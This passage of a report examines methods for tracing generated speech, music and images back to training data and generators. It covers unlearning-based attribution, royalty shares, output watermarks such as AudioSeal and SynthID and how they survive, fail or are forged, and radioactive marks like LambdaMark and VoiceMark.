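θ_new = θ + (1/N) F⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ẑ; θ)

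F, the Fisher information matrix, replaces H and makes the step smaller for weights that matter to the rest of the training data. To reduce computation, the researchers keep only one number per weight. Each training track's score is the increase in its loss after the step. The step takes about 20 minutes on one high-end processor, and measuring the loss on every track takes about five hours on eight.

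For their main test, the researchers made the model unlearn 40 training tracks, one at a time, and checked whether the unlearned track received the highest score. It always did with the best settings, but with a poor choice of settings its average rank was about 6,616, because the software had been unlearning the silence added to the end of short tracks, which many other tracks also contain. The quality of the model's music hardly changed in any of the tests.

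The test is useful for catching this kind of mistake, and it shows that the software can unlearn one track without damaging the model. But the correct answer was almost guaranteed, because the unlearning step deliberately raises the loss on the same track that the test is then used to find. Choi and colleagues compare this to a model accidentally generating an exact copy of a training track. The result is of little help in judging a new song that draws on many tracks and copies none. Choi and colleagues also used the same 40 tracks to choose the settings.

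The researchers generated 16 new songs and compared the unlearning scores for them with scores from four other methods. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.56. The unlearning scores were concentrated on a few training tracks, but this does not show that the method identified the right ones. The researchers did not test whether the highest-scoring tracks mattered by retraining the model without them.

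Public accounts of the work went further than the paper. Sony AI's *Protecting Creator’s Rights in the Age of AI* (2025) suggests that unlearning could reveal "which human works shaped a machine's composition". Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group’s blueprint for AI music detection tech is promising* reports "perfect identification" of a known training track, which is true of the 40 tracks. It also concludes that the method can pinpoint influential songs even when the output doesn't obviously resemble them, which the paper does not test. Sony has not announced a product.

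The same approach, unlearning the output, has better evidence in images. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues test attribution methods by removing the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 highest-ranked pictures from a training set of about 100,000, retraining the model, and measuring how much worse it reproduces the output. They report that unlearning does well on this test. Because it takes about two hours per output, they also trained an embedding network to predict its rankings, and this network can search for influential pictures in seconds. They did not run the removal test on Stable Diffusion, where repeated retraining would take too much computation.

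These results seem to conflict with the 4.7 percent agreement in the table above, which is slightly worse than guessing. One reason may be that Murata and colleagues used only 20 of the 400 pictures in each style and added up their scores. They also applied unlearning to only a small part of the network, which worked poorly in Sony's tests, where the unlearned track had an average rank of 103 instead of 1. Finding several hundred influential pictures may also be easier than ranking whole styles. Whatever the reason, success on one attribution task doesn't guarantee success on another.

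### Methods that give every output the same sources

An attribution method can fail by naming much the same training tracks whatever the output is, which nobody would notice from a single result. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026) check for this in *ARIA* by scoring all the training segments for many outputs, then calculating how strongly the scores for one output correlate with those for another. The average absolute correlation, κ, ranges from 0, when the lists of scores are uncorrelated, to 1, when they are effectively the same.

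The researchers first tried the check on a small model of piano music that other researchers had already retrained many times on parts of its data. TRAK predicted the effects of removing data best, with a correlation of 0.318 between predicted and actual effects, and had the lowest κ, 0.022. GradDot predicted them worst, with a correlation of 0.089, and had the highest κ, 0.129. Two other methods fell between them, and across all four, a lower κ went with better predictions. Four methods are too few to establish a general rule, and even the best of them predicted the effects rather weakly.

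They then applied the check to a larger model that generates audio in three stages, from broad musical content to fine detail. For TRAK, κ was 0.076 in the first stage, 0.991 in the second and 0.641 in the third, so in the second stage it gave almost the same ranking for all 7,148 test outputs. Grad-Cos did the same in that stage, with a κ of 0.997. Its highest-ranked tracks also had strikingly similar timbres, so a listener who saw the list for one song might well have found it convincing.

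A low κ is necessary for useful attribution but far from sufficient, since random scores would easily pass the check. But the check takes little work once the scores exist, so anyone who presents attribution scores in a dispute could also be asked for the scores of some unrelated outputs.

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, measure how much of the scores is shared in this way. They fine-tuned four music models on 30,000 ten-second segments and generated 480 outputs from each. They then split every score into three parts:

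score = global part + group part + specific part

The global part is the segment's average score over all outputs. The group part is the average of what remains within a cluster of outputs with similar scores, and the specific part is whatever is left for the single output. The global part made up between 1.4 and 65 percent of the variation in the scores, depending on the method and the model. Chance alone would produce about 0.2 percent. TRAK was at the low end, and methods that multiply gradients without weighting were at the high end.

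To check that the parts were meaningful, the researchers removed the 3,000 segments that scored highest on one part, fine-tuned the model again and compared the result with removing 3,000 random segments. For each part, the removal worsened the outputs it was expected to affect, but the effects were small. Removing the segments with the highest specific scores for a prompt made each token (a short unit of coded sound) of the matching outputs between 0.3 and 2.3 percent less probable, relative to other outputs in the cluster. Those segments made up a tenth of the fine-tuning data, so the effect of one artist's recordings would usually be smaller.

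### Finding known sources among 228,000 clips

*TRUEMUSE* (Yu and Liu, 2026) describes a benchmark of models whose final training clips are known. Yu and Liu fine-tuned three public text-to-music models on one, three or six clips at a time, with each set representing a particular melody, instrument, musician or genre. The resulting 648 models generated 95,456 samples. The task is to find the clips used to fine-tune the model that generated a given sample, in a collection that also contains 228,000 unrelated clips.

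Yu and Liu tested methods that search by similarity, using embeddings from four music networks, and don't involve the generating model. They left out methods that use the model's weights because no code was available for the existing ones. The benchmark therefore tests whether similarity can find known sources. It doesn't establish that a given clip influenced a given sample, because a model fine-tuned on six clips may have used only two of them for a particular song.

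The 50 musicians are the closest thing in the benchmark to a person's likeness, although a musician's style also includes instruments and arrangements. With three clips per musician, the search placed 30.5 percent of the clips among its first ten results. Yu and Liu then trained an extra layer to bring samples and their sources closer together, which raised the figure to 35.2 percent. With six clips per musician, the figure fell to 21.4 percent. They conclude that more clips make attribution harder, but there were also twice as many clips to find, and the average number found rose slightly, from 1.06 to 1.28.

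These figures come from only seven or eight musicians, because Yu and Liu used the others to train and adjust the extra layer. The test conditions favored the search, since each model had just trained intensively on a handful of clips and the prompts asked for that musician by a special code word. Even so, the search missed about two thirds of the clips. Similarity search would probably do considerably worse on a commercial model that learned from thousands of musicians at once.

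### Voices and faces

Researchers have published very little on estimating one person's influence on synthetic speech or generated faces. GUDA's groups were object classes and artistic styles, and the other studies in this section concern music or ordinary pictures. The error rates for voices and faces are therefore unknown.

Kim and colleagues' retraining experiment comes closest to such an estimate for speech, although they ran it to study unlearning. About 0.015 of the clones' similarity to the ten speakers is attributable to those speakers' own data, after subtracting the small loss in similarity for speakers who were in neither training set. The figure covers all ten speakers together and comes from a single retrained model.

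Their experiment has one advantage over the studies of pictures and music, because it measured the likeness itself. The loss on a clip reflects everything in it, including the words, the speed and the background noise. A person's recordings could lower the loss by teaching the model how a radio studio sounds, without bringing the synthetic voice closer to theirs. In a dispute about likeness, an auditor should generate speech from both models and compare each one's speaker similarity to the person's voice.

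The influence of a person's data is easier to determine for fine-tuned clones. When an adapter is trained on only one customer's voice, the shared model without the adapter is the counterfactual model for the fine-tuning stage, so no estimate is needed. In the Alania-2 tests, fine-tuning raised similarity by about 0.11 compared with using the shared model and a reference clip. Without the clip, the shared model would have had no information about which voice to imitate, so fine-tuning would account for nearly all of the resemblance.

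For a zero-shot clone, an auditor would need the operator's request logs instead.

### "Thirty percent of this song"

The counterfactual definition doesn't provide the total needed to turn attribution scores into shares, such as a claim that 30 percent of a song comes from one artist. Such shares could be used to decide payments. As Han and colleagues describe in their study of music models, researchers have proposed dividing royalties according to attribution scores, and European authors' societies want payment when a work has influenced an output.

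The two raspy voices illustrate this, because their exact effects are known. Removing one person accounts for 0.6 percent of the joint effect. Adding that person first, to a model with neither, accounts for 99 percent. The Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages over every order in which people could join, gives 50 percent. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Shapley values add up to the joint effect and treat identical contributors equally, which makes them attractive for payments. In principle, though, they require a model for every possible combination of people, or 1,024 models for ten people.

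A percentage often comes from rescaling the scores. Choi and colleagues, for example, plot their scores after a softmax, a formula that makes any list of numbers add up to 1. They use it to compare methods, not to divide credit. If three artists score 2, 1 and 0, a softmax gives them shares of 67, 24 and 9 percent. In units half as large, the same scores would be 4, 2 and 0, and the shares would become 87, 12 and 2 percent, even though the ranking and the model are unchanged. The shares would still add up to 100 percent if the scores were random or the real source was missing from the list.

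The estimates are too rough to set royalty shares. GUDA often identified the most influential class, but its full ranking of the ten classes had a correlation of only 0.265 with the ranking from retraining. This matters because a royalty scheme would also pay the people ranked lower. The global component of the scores could also send part of each payment to the same few tracks for every song. That component can be removed, but the result then depends on how the outputs are grouped. When Han and colleagues switched from grouping by genre to grouping by similar scores, between 20 and 57 percent of the 50 highest-ranked segments for an output changed.

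A developer that wants to pay artists could still agree with them on a formula, which could include attribution scores. The resulting percentage would be a term of the contract. A narrower statement is much easier to defend as evidence in a dispute. For example, a party could state that leaving out the artist's recordings lowered the similarity to her voice from 0.70 to 0.55 on average over five training runs, while leaving out random recordings of the same length lowered it to 0.69.

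## Watermarks that a generator puts in its outputs

A company that runs a generator can make its outputs easier to trace by hiding a watermark in each one, a faint signal that matching software can detect.

Instead of watermarking its generator's outputs, a company could keep a copy of them all. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Watermarking for AI-Generated Content*, object that this takes a lot of storage, exposes private requests and doesn't work for models that people run on their own computers. The company could also use software that looks for accidental traces of synthesis, but such software seldom has a false positive rate below 1 in 1,000 and gets worse as generators improve.

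### How AudioSeal marks speech

AudioSeal, a watermark for speech, consists of two neural networks, which San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) describe in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*. The embedder takes a recording s and computes a quiet signal δ of the same length. The marked recording is simply their sum:

s_marked = s + δ

The detector gives each 1/16,000-second sample of a recording a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain the mark.

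San Roman and colleagues trained the two networks together on 4,500 hours of speech, penalising audible changes, missed marks and false detections. The embedder learned to put most of δ where louder speech at the same moment and pitch masks it. Listeners rated the marked speech 77 out of 100 on average, against 80 for the originals.

During training, software also damaged the marked clips before they reached the detector. It removed the mark from random stretches so the detector would learn where a mark starts and stops. It also applied edits such as echo, noise or MP3 compression, and more often chose the edits that caused the most errors. The mark is therefore most likely to survive the kinds of edits that its developers included in training.

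By default, AudioSeal flags a clip if its average score is above 0.5, so it can miss a short insertion. If someone splices 2.5 seconds of marked speech into a ten-second recording, the average will be only about 0.25, although the individual scores show exactly where the insertion is.

An AudioSeal watermark can also carry 16 bits, enough for 65,536 messages, which a provider can use to identify a model, an account or a date. The software averages each bit over the marked samples, then returns the registered identifier that differs from the result in the fewest bits. San Roman and colleagues report that this method almost always identified the right model among 1,000.

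Some identifier will always be the closest match to the recovered bits, even when an edit has destroyed the payload. Suppose a provider has assigned 1,000 random 16-bit identifiers. If the recovered bits are pure noise, they will still be within two bits of some identifier about 88 percent of the time. With 32-bit identifiers, the chance would fall to about 1 in 8,000. A provider that names an account from the closest match should therefore also report how many bits failed to match. Searching a large roster of voices also produces close matches by chance.

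WavMark, an older system, hides 32 bits in each second of audio. Ten of them form a fixed pattern that helps the software find the other 22. The software checks for this pattern every 0.05 seconds along the recording, which is slow, and it can't find marks in stretches shorter than a second.

The detector's false positive rate matters most on large platforms. If a platform checks a billion clips a day, as in San Roman and colleagues' example, a rate of 0.1 percent means about a million false alarms. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) acknowledges that AudioSeal has no mathematical limit on this rate, though some watermarks do. The rate therefore has to be measured, which takes a lot of unmarked audio. A test with no false alarms in 100 clips rules out only rates above about 3 percent.

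### Marks in use today

Google DeepMind's SynthID is probably the most widely used output watermark. Like AudioSeal, it uses one model to add the mark and another to find it, according to the laboratory. Google DeepMind introduced it for images in 2023 and later extended it to audio, video and text. The trade site PPC Land reports that by May 2026 it was in more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. InfoQ (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI, the South Korean company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs among its adopters.

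Google opened its dedicated detector to everyone in October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Until then, only selected testers could use it. The detector covers content from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and will soon cover content from Apple, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. ElevenLabs is not on that list, and its *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated* warns that Google's tools cannot yet read ElevenLabs' marks, even though they share a brand name with Google's.

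| Provider | What it marks with SynthID | Who can check | Some gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, video and audio from its AI tools | Anyone | Its detector does not read ElevenLabs' marks |
| OpenAI | Supported images and audio | Anyone, with OpenAI's or Google's detector | OpenAI's detector does not accept video; some products and export routes add no mark |
| ElevenLabs | Speech first, with music and other audio to follow | Anyone with a free account, with ElevenLabs' detector | No marks before June 2026; generally none from outside models offered on its site |

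If ElevenLabs' detector finds no watermark, it falls back on an older classifier that estimates from the sound whether the audio was generated, and it returns a positive result if either method does. ElevenLabs' *Audio detector* reports 99 percent precision and 80 percent recall for the classifier on unmodified files, and states that it may produce false positives. Anyone who relies on a positive result as evidence should find out which method produced it.

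### What a detected mark establishes

A genuine mark shows that a provider's system produced or processed the file. It does not show that the file is fake, because Google also puts its SynthID mark on content that people have only edited with its AI tools. A real photograph of a politician could carry the mark because someone used one of those tools to retouch the background.

The mark also doesn't identify the person whose voice or face appears in the file. OpenAI warns that its detector does not reveal who created a file or why. A provider can sometimes learn more from its own records. Fletcher writes in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* that ElevenLabs gives each audio file a unique pattern and can trace files to the user who generated them. If the company has also kept the reference clip or the name of the requested voice, those records could show whom the user wanted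 to imitate. Without such records, the investigator has to go back to comparing voices.

In Greene's case, a watermark in a NotebookLM podcast would only confirm that Google generated the audio, which nobody disputes. AudioSeal's embedder works on finished audio and receives no information about the recordings used to train the speech model.

### Adding the source of the training data

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *DualMark*, try to include that information. They give each training clip a string of bits, half of which identifies the model and half the collection that the clip came from. Software writes these bits into the clip's spectrogram, a chart of its frequencies over time. The researchers then fine-tune AudioLDM, a public model that generates audio from text, with the loss

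total loss = generation loss + 0.1 × watermark loss

The watermark loss is high when a fixed decoder can't read the right bits from the model's output, so the model learns to produce both halves of the mark itself.

DualMark's mark comes from the model's weights, so a user can't avoid it by deleting a separate marking step. Deleting that step from AudioSeal, which adds its mark separately, reduced its detection rate to zero. DualMark identified marked outputs about as well as an intact AudioSeal, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 97 percent. In identifying the source of the training data, DualMark had an AUC of 0.915 and found 84 percent of true cases.

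The second result has a weakness. The training set was 1,000 music clips in ten genres, the researchers treated each genre as a separate source, and the text prompts named the genre. The model could therefore have learned to add the jazz code whenever a prompt asked for jazz, whichever recordings had shaped the music. The researchers did not test this by retraining the model without one of the genres. Two presenters with similar voices would be much harder to separate than two genres, and the code attached to an output might have little to do with whose recordings influenced it.

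DualMark also depends on the developer's honesty, because the developer decides which code each recording gets. A developer could give unlicensed recordings no code, or train on Greene's programmes under the hired actor's code, in which case the decoder would attribute the output to the actor. The method might suit a company that wants to track its own licensed collections, but a performer who distrusts the developer needs a mark that she can put in her recordings before publishing them.

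### Recognising a model without a mark

A developer can also train a speech model so that its output is easy to recognise without embedding a message in it. *Traceable TTS* (Zhao, Niu and colleagues, 2025) does this by training F5-TTS alongside a network that learns to recognise its speech. In each of ten rounds, the researchers fine-tuned F5-TTS to make its speech easier to recognise, then trained the recogniser on the new speech. The two networks cooperate, unlike the similar pair in many image generators, where the generator learns to fool the other network. Measures of speech quality did not fall.

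The recogniser distinguished this speech from real recordings almost perfectly, but so did one trained on the original F5-TTS in the ordinary way. A harder test added speech from three other speech synthesis systems. At the threshold where false positives and misses were equally common, joint training reduced both error rates from 19 to 11.5 percent. Both rates rose to about 24 percent when noise was added and to about 23 percent when the pitch was raised. These rates are too high to identify the source of a single disputed clip, and the method provides no payload to identify an account.

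*TTS-Guard* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for a company that suspects another service is running a stolen copy of its speech model. The company takes a reference clip of one speaker, X, and adds faint noise that makes its own model imitate another speaker, Y. It tunes the noise to work on altered copies of its model but not on unrelated models. It then sends the clip to the suspected service with a series of texts and counts how many of the results sound more like Y than X.

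On five public models, the trick worked in 96.4 percent of queries to the protected model and 5.8 percent of queries to unrelated ones. It worked in only 62 percent of queries to smaller models trained to imitate the protected one. A full test uses 20 queries and is positive if at least 14 results are closer to Y. Yue and colleagues report a false positive rate of 4.7 percent for this test, but if each query independently had a 5.8 percent chance of error, 14 errors out of 20 would almost never happen. The errors may repeat whenever the company uses the same clip, in which case extra queries would help less than the researchers suggest.

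TTS-Guard tests a service, so it can't show where a clip found online came from. Like Cai and colleagues' membership test, it also works only on services that accept reference clips. A positive result would be evidence of whose model the service runs, but not of whose recordings trained it.

### How well marks survive ordinary edits

In *LambdaMark* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), AudioSeal and WavMark each reached about 91 percent accuracy, averaged over undistorted audio and eleven common distortions. Half of the test clips had no mark, and neither detector flagged any of them, so all the errors were missed marks. The table gives the share of marked clips that each detector found, and its last row is calculated from the others.

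| Condition | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 100% | 100% |
| Average over all 12 conditions | 82.3% | 81.8% |
| Phase shift (a change in how the sound's frequencies line up) | 4% | 18% |
| Random noise at 20 decibels | 4% | 1% |
| Average over the other 10 conditions | 97.9% | 96.3% |

Both detectors found nearly all the marks in most conditions and almost none in two, so the average is a poor guide to any particular clip. Those two distortions also made the speech sound much worse, lowering an automatic quality score from about 4.5 out of 5 to between 1.9 and 2.4. Someone who wanted a convincing fake would therefore have a reason to avoid them, but a clip recorded from a loudspeaker in a noisy room might lose its mark by accident.

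These figures come from Li and colleagues, who developed a competing watermark, LambdaMark, and tested 100 clips and their marked versions. Another of their results looks wrong. They recovered AudioSeal's payload bits no better than by guessing, even from undistorted audio. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), which also presents a competing watermark, reports that AudioSeal's full payload survived MP3 and AAC compression every time. Li and colleagues may have set up the payload test incorrectly, which wouldn't necessarily affect their detection results but is a reason to want independent ones.

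Neural codecs, which compress speech with a neural network and then rebuild it, are a bigger threat to watermarks than MP3. In the same codec tests, AudioSeal's detection rate was between 55 and 91 percent after one codec, depending on the quality setting, and zero after another. WavMark's mark did not survive either codec. *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), an independent benchmark that reproduced nine watermarks on speech and music, also covers changes made by generative models. These changes can weaken a mark even when no one intends to remove it. Researchers have also deliberately removed several published audio watermarks.

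For SynthID in speech, Fletcher reports that the mark survives compression, trimming and changes of speed, but gives no detection rates.

### Forged marks

A file can also carry the watermark of a generator that did not make it. Attackers with access to a detector can add a false mark to clean audio, and *Yours or Mine?* (2025) reports replacing one audio watermark with another almost every time. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) reports that a forger needs only one marked picture to fake some image watermarks. ElevenLabs says nobody can copy its marks onto audio it did not generate, but it published no test with that claim.

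Someone could make a genuine recording look synthetic by forging a watermark on it. Chatterbox, Resemble AI's public speech model, adds a watermark to every clip, so a lot of synthetic speech online carries the same mark. Deepfake detectors trained on such speech can learn to rely on the mark instead of signs of synthesis. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) found that adding a watermark to real speech made these detectors more likely to classify it as fake, while removing one from synthetic speech made them more likely to classify it as real. When a watermark detector and a deepfake detector agree, their results may therefore not be independent evidence.

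A public detector lets more people check files, but it also lets forgers test their forgeries. A provider can protect itself by keeping records of its outputs. For example, if a forger copied the watermark from an ElevenLabs file to another recording, the company could look up the original and see that the audio was different. A payload that points to a signed record could let outsiders make a similar check.

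### Missing marks

A file without a mark may still be synthetic. OpenAI says such a file may predate its watermarks, come from an unsupported product, be too short, or have lost its mark through editing. Someone who runs an open model can choose one that adds no mark, or delete the watermarking step. According to *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, nothing ElevenLabs generated before June 2026 carries a SynthID mark, so testing for that mark can't identify the company's earlier files.

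Even when a provider marks everything it generates, the value of finding no mark depends on what has happened to the file. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such a provider generated a clip, and that the provider's detector performs as AudioSeal did in Li and colleagues' tests. Finding no mark would lower that chance to about 15 percent at the average detection rate, but only to 49 percent if the clip had been through the noise or phase-shift distortion. Investigators often don't know a clip's history, so they can't tell which figure applies. Either way, the clip could still be synthetic speech from another system.

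## Marking recordings so that training on them can be detected

A performer can watermark her recordings so that she can detect whether someone trained a model on them. If the model learns the mark along with her voice, a detector can find the mark in the speech the model generates. She needs nothing from the model's developer except samples of that speech. Researchers call such a watermark radioactive. The term originally described a method for image classifiers, and *TextSeal* (2026) uses it for text models that inherit a detectable bias from watermarked training data.

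### Why most inaudible marks disappear

*Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (Epple, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AudioSeal watermarks in training music can be detected in a model's output. The researchers fine-tuned MusicGen, a public music model, on about 4,300 ten-second clips, once with AudioSeal marks in half of them and once with no marks. Both models then continued the openings of 200 marked clips. AudioSeal's detector could not distinguish the two models' outputs (AUC 0.49).

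The likely reason is that MusicGen learns from tokens made by a neural codec, which discards details that aren't needed to rebuild the sound. An inaudible watermark consists of such details. After audio passed through the codec, with no model training, AudioSeal's detector was right only 57 percent of the time. Applying the mark 50 times raised this to 89 percent and the AUC after training to 0.71, but lowered the marked music's automatic quality score from 4.4 to 1.9 out of 5.

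Simpler marks worked better. A constant audible tone gave an AUC of 0.78, and a tone at 10 hertz, too low for people to hear, gave 0.71. These tones are the same in every clip, whereas AudioSeal computes a new signal for each recording, which may give a model less of a pattern to learn. But a developer can remove the 10-hertz tone with an ordinary filter.

Tralie, Amery and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models*, hid a faint echo instead:

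x_marked[n] = x[n] + 0.4 · x[n − 75]

Here x[n] is the n-th sample, at 44,100 samples per second, so the echo follows the original by 1.7 thousandths of a second, too soon for listeners to hear it separately. A standard transform of a model's output shows the echo as a peak at its delay. Three kinds of model, trained on singing, guitar or drums, all reproduced the echo, but every training clip carried it. The echo was weaker in the more complex models and after fine-tuning. Only about 50 delays are usable, far too few to give each performer a different one.

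### How LambdaMark works

LambdaMark, which Li and colleagues introduced in June 2026, changes a higher-level description of the speech. A public encoder network turns each 1/25 of a second of audio into a list of 768 numbers that reflect what the speaker says and how it sounds. LambdaMark shifts every list in the same direction, and a vocoder synthesises a new recording from the shifted lists.

The direction depends on a 32-bit message that the performer chooses. A small network converts the message into a list f of 768 numbers with length 1. If z(t) is the description of the speech at step t, the marked version is

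z_marked(t) = z(t) + α · ‖z‖ · f

where ‖z‖ is the average length of the clip's lists and α sets the strength of the mark. LambdaMark learns α in training, up to a fixed maximum. Multiplying by ‖z‖ makes the shift larger when the description has larger values, so the mark is neither too weak in rich audio nor too strong in sparse audio.

To find the mark, the detector runs a recording through the same encoder and averages the lists over all T steps:

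z̄ = [z(1) + … + z(T)] / T

Because the speech changes from step to step, averaging removes much of its variation but leaves the constant shift. A second small network then gives a score for whether a mark is present and reads the 32-bit message. During training, the software synthesises each marked clip and encodes it again before trying to read the message, so the mark has to survive the same conversion that a real detector would perform.

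Marked clips all contain the same shift. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on them learns the shift as a feature of the speech, much as it would learn an accent.

### Fine-tuning on marked speech

Li and colleagues marked 2,500 clips from VCTK and 2,500 from the audiobook collection LibriSpeech. They fine-tuned three models on each set: YourTTS, which produces speech from text; AudioLDM2, which generates many kinds of audio from descriptions; and SemanticVocoder, which turns high-level descriptions into sound. They checked 100 outputs from each model, along with outputs from models that had not trained on the marked clips. In the table, "Adapter" means that fine-tuning trained only an adapter rather than the whole model.

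| Model | AudioMarkNet, VCTK: accuracy | LambdaMark, VCTK: accuracy | LambdaMark, VCTK: marked outputs found | LambdaMark, VCTK: bits recovered | LambdaMark, LibriSpeech: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | 100% | 99% | 98% | 92% | 99.5% |
| SemanticVocoder | 50% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| SemanticVocoder, adapter | 50% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| AudioLDM2 | 50% | 98% | 96% | 81% | 94.5% |
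| AudioLDM2, adapter | 50% | 91.5% | 83% | 70% | 84.5% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 percent, because half of the outputs came from models without the mark. All of LambdaMark's errors in these tests were missed marks, so an accuracy of 91.5 percent means it missed 17 of 100 marked outputs. The near-perfect results for SemanticVocoder are the least informative, because LambdaMark uses that vocoder to make its marked recordings.

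The absence of false positives is encouraging, but the test used only 100 unmarked outputs per model. A stricter comparison would use models fine-tuned on the unmarked originals of the same clips, because the detector might be partly responding to other effects of fine-tuning on that speech.

AudioMarkNet, an earlier radioactive watermark, hides its signal in selected frequencies of the speech. It did slightly better than LambdaMark on YourTTS but failed completely on the other models. Li and colleagues add that it supports only the 11 VCTK speakers used to develop it, so they did not test it on LibriSpeech. *AudioMarkNet* (Zong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports broader success, stating that the method detected fake speech from both open-source and commercial text-to-speech models, whereas Li and colleagues describe the original tests as limited to YourTTS. Each group was testing its own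 watermark, so an independent comparison would be useful.

LambdaMark also did worse on Spark-TTS, a model that generates speech as a sequence of tokens. Even with a stronger mark, Li and colleagues recovered only 74 percent of the bits. This is a serious limitation because several current voice cloning systems, including CosyVoice2, use tokens.

### Fewer marked clips, and the cost in sound

With only 100 marked LibriSpeech clips, LambdaMark detected the mark in 99 percent of YourTTS's outputs and all of SemanticVocoder's. For AudioLDM2, it detected the mark in 59 percent of outputs with 100 clips and 96 percent with 500. A performer with an hour or two of recordings could therefore plausibly leave a detectable mark in a model fine-tuned only on those recordings.

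These smaller sets still consisted entirely of marked clips. Li and colleagues did not report a test with a mix of marked and unmarked speech, which is what a developer would usually train on, knowingly or not. Epple and colleagues tested mixtures using their audible tone, and the AUC fell from 0.78 with half of the clips marked to 0.68 with a tenth marked. It was still above chance with 1 percent marked. Detection would probably weaken sooner with an inaudible mark as the share of marked clips fell.

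LambdaMark resynthesises the whole recording, so it alters more than AudioSeal does. On an automatic measure of similarity to the original, marked LibriSpeech clips scored 4.44 out of 5, compared with 4.94 for AudioSeal. On a measure of how natural the speech sounds, LambdaMark scored slightly higher, 4.66 against 4.49. Li and colleagues did not report ratings from human listeners or measure whether the speaker still sounded like the same person. The output has 24,000 samples per second, too few to represent frequencies above 12 kilohertz. That may not matter for a podcast, but a singer's or studio voice actor's recording would lose part of its sound.

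Marking could also make a performer's genuine recordings look fake, because some deepfake detectors learn to treat a watermark as a sign of synthesis, as the previous section described. *The Watermark Shortcut* reports that a commercial detector also rated real speech as more likely to be fake once it carried a watermark. Nobody has published such a test for LambdaMark.

### A mark that survives zero-shot cloning

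LambdaMark's tests involve training a model, but zero-shot cloning copies a voice from a reference clip without further training. *VoiceMark* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a watermark designed for zero-shot cloning. The cloning model copies the characteristics of the voice in the clip but not the words, so VoiceMark puts its watermark in those characteristics.

VoiceMark uses a codec that describes speech in eight layers. The codec's developers trained the first layer to hold mainly the words, which leaves most of the information about the speaker to the other seven. It writes a 16-bit message into these seven layers and rebuilds the audio. Its detector trains on clips that software has cut up, shuffled, partly replaced with unmarked audio, and compressed. These changes imitate the effects of cloning, so the detector doesn't need to train on any particular cloning model.

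Li, Wu and colleagues marked reference clips from 150 speakers and cloned the voices with three systems. "Wrong source" is the share of clones whose recovered message was closer to one of 99 random messages than to the right one.

| Cloning system | VoiceMark: bits correct | VoiceMark: wrong source | AudioSeal: bits correct | WavMark: bits correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice | 96.4% | 11.2% | 50.8% | 49.9% |
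| F5-TTS | 97.9% | 7.0% | 51.3% | 49.9% |
| MaskGCT | 95.7% | 14.1% | 50.6% | 49.9% |

The paper describes these results as over 95 percent detection accuracy, but that figure is the share of message bits recovered correctly, and guessing would get half of them right. The wrong-source rates are more relevant to a dispute. With 100 possible sources, the closest message pointed to the wrong one for between 1 in 14 and 1 in 7 clones. The true source was also always among the candidates in the test, whereas many real clones would come from unmarked clips.

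Fifteen listeners rated the similarity of VoiceMark's marked clips to the originals at 4.25 out of 5, compared with 4.67 for AudioSeal.

VoiceMark shows that a marked clip was the reference for a cloned voice, which tests of the training set cannot show. But if a mark can pass from a reference clip into the output, finding it there does not prove that the model was trained on marked recordings. An auditor testing for training should therefore generate speech without giving the model any marked audio.

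### Secret inputs, and photographs of faces

A data owner can also alter recordings so that a model trained on them gives preset answers to secret inputs. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2025) tested this on models that classify sounds in *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification*. The owner creates ten artificial noises, called keys, keeps them secret, and assigns each a random label, such as one of the spoken words the model recognises. The owner then slightly alters 1 percent of the recordings, aiming to make training on them move the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the labelled keys would.

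Later, the owner plays the K keys to the suspected model and counts how many get their assigned label. If there are C possible labels and the model did not train on the data, the probability of at least m matches is

P = Σ (K choose j) · (1/C)^j · (1 − 1/C)^(K−j), summed from j = m to K

With ten keys and 50 labels, three or more matches would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. Bouaziz and colleagues report probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁵, but they combined the results of five separately trained models, and an accused company may have only one. They also tested only models with the same design as the one they used to make the changes. Some altered recordings had audible flaws.

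Guo, Guo and colleagues, in *AUDIO WATERMARK* (2025), use a related method to detect whether a speaker recognition model was trained on a protected voice collection. They report 95 percent success across ten models. Neither study tested a model that generates speech, so it is unclear whether a voice generator would learn such responses.

*Generative Watermarking Against Unauthorized Subject-Driven Image Synthesis* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a close equivalent of a radioactive voice mark for faces. One network adds a faint pattern to a person's photographs, and a second, the detector, learns to find traces of that pattern in generated images. The person can improve the detector by fine-tuning an image generator on the marked photographs and training the detector on the images it produces.

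They tested the method on faces and artistic styles, using two ways of fine-tuning an image generator on a few pictures. The detector was right more than 98 percent of the time when the owner knew which generator and prompts the other side would use, but only about 74 percent of the time when the owner knew neither. It was right about 90 percent of the time with half of the pictures marked and 80 percent with a quarter marked. These image generators are several years old. Li and colleagues have since described an image watermark, HMARK, that works on the same principle as LambdaMark.

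### What a matching message proves

LambdaMark's detection score responds to any LambdaMark watermark, whoever added it, and its false positive rate is known only from tests on sample clips. The 32-bit message can provide much better evidence if the performer chose it at random.

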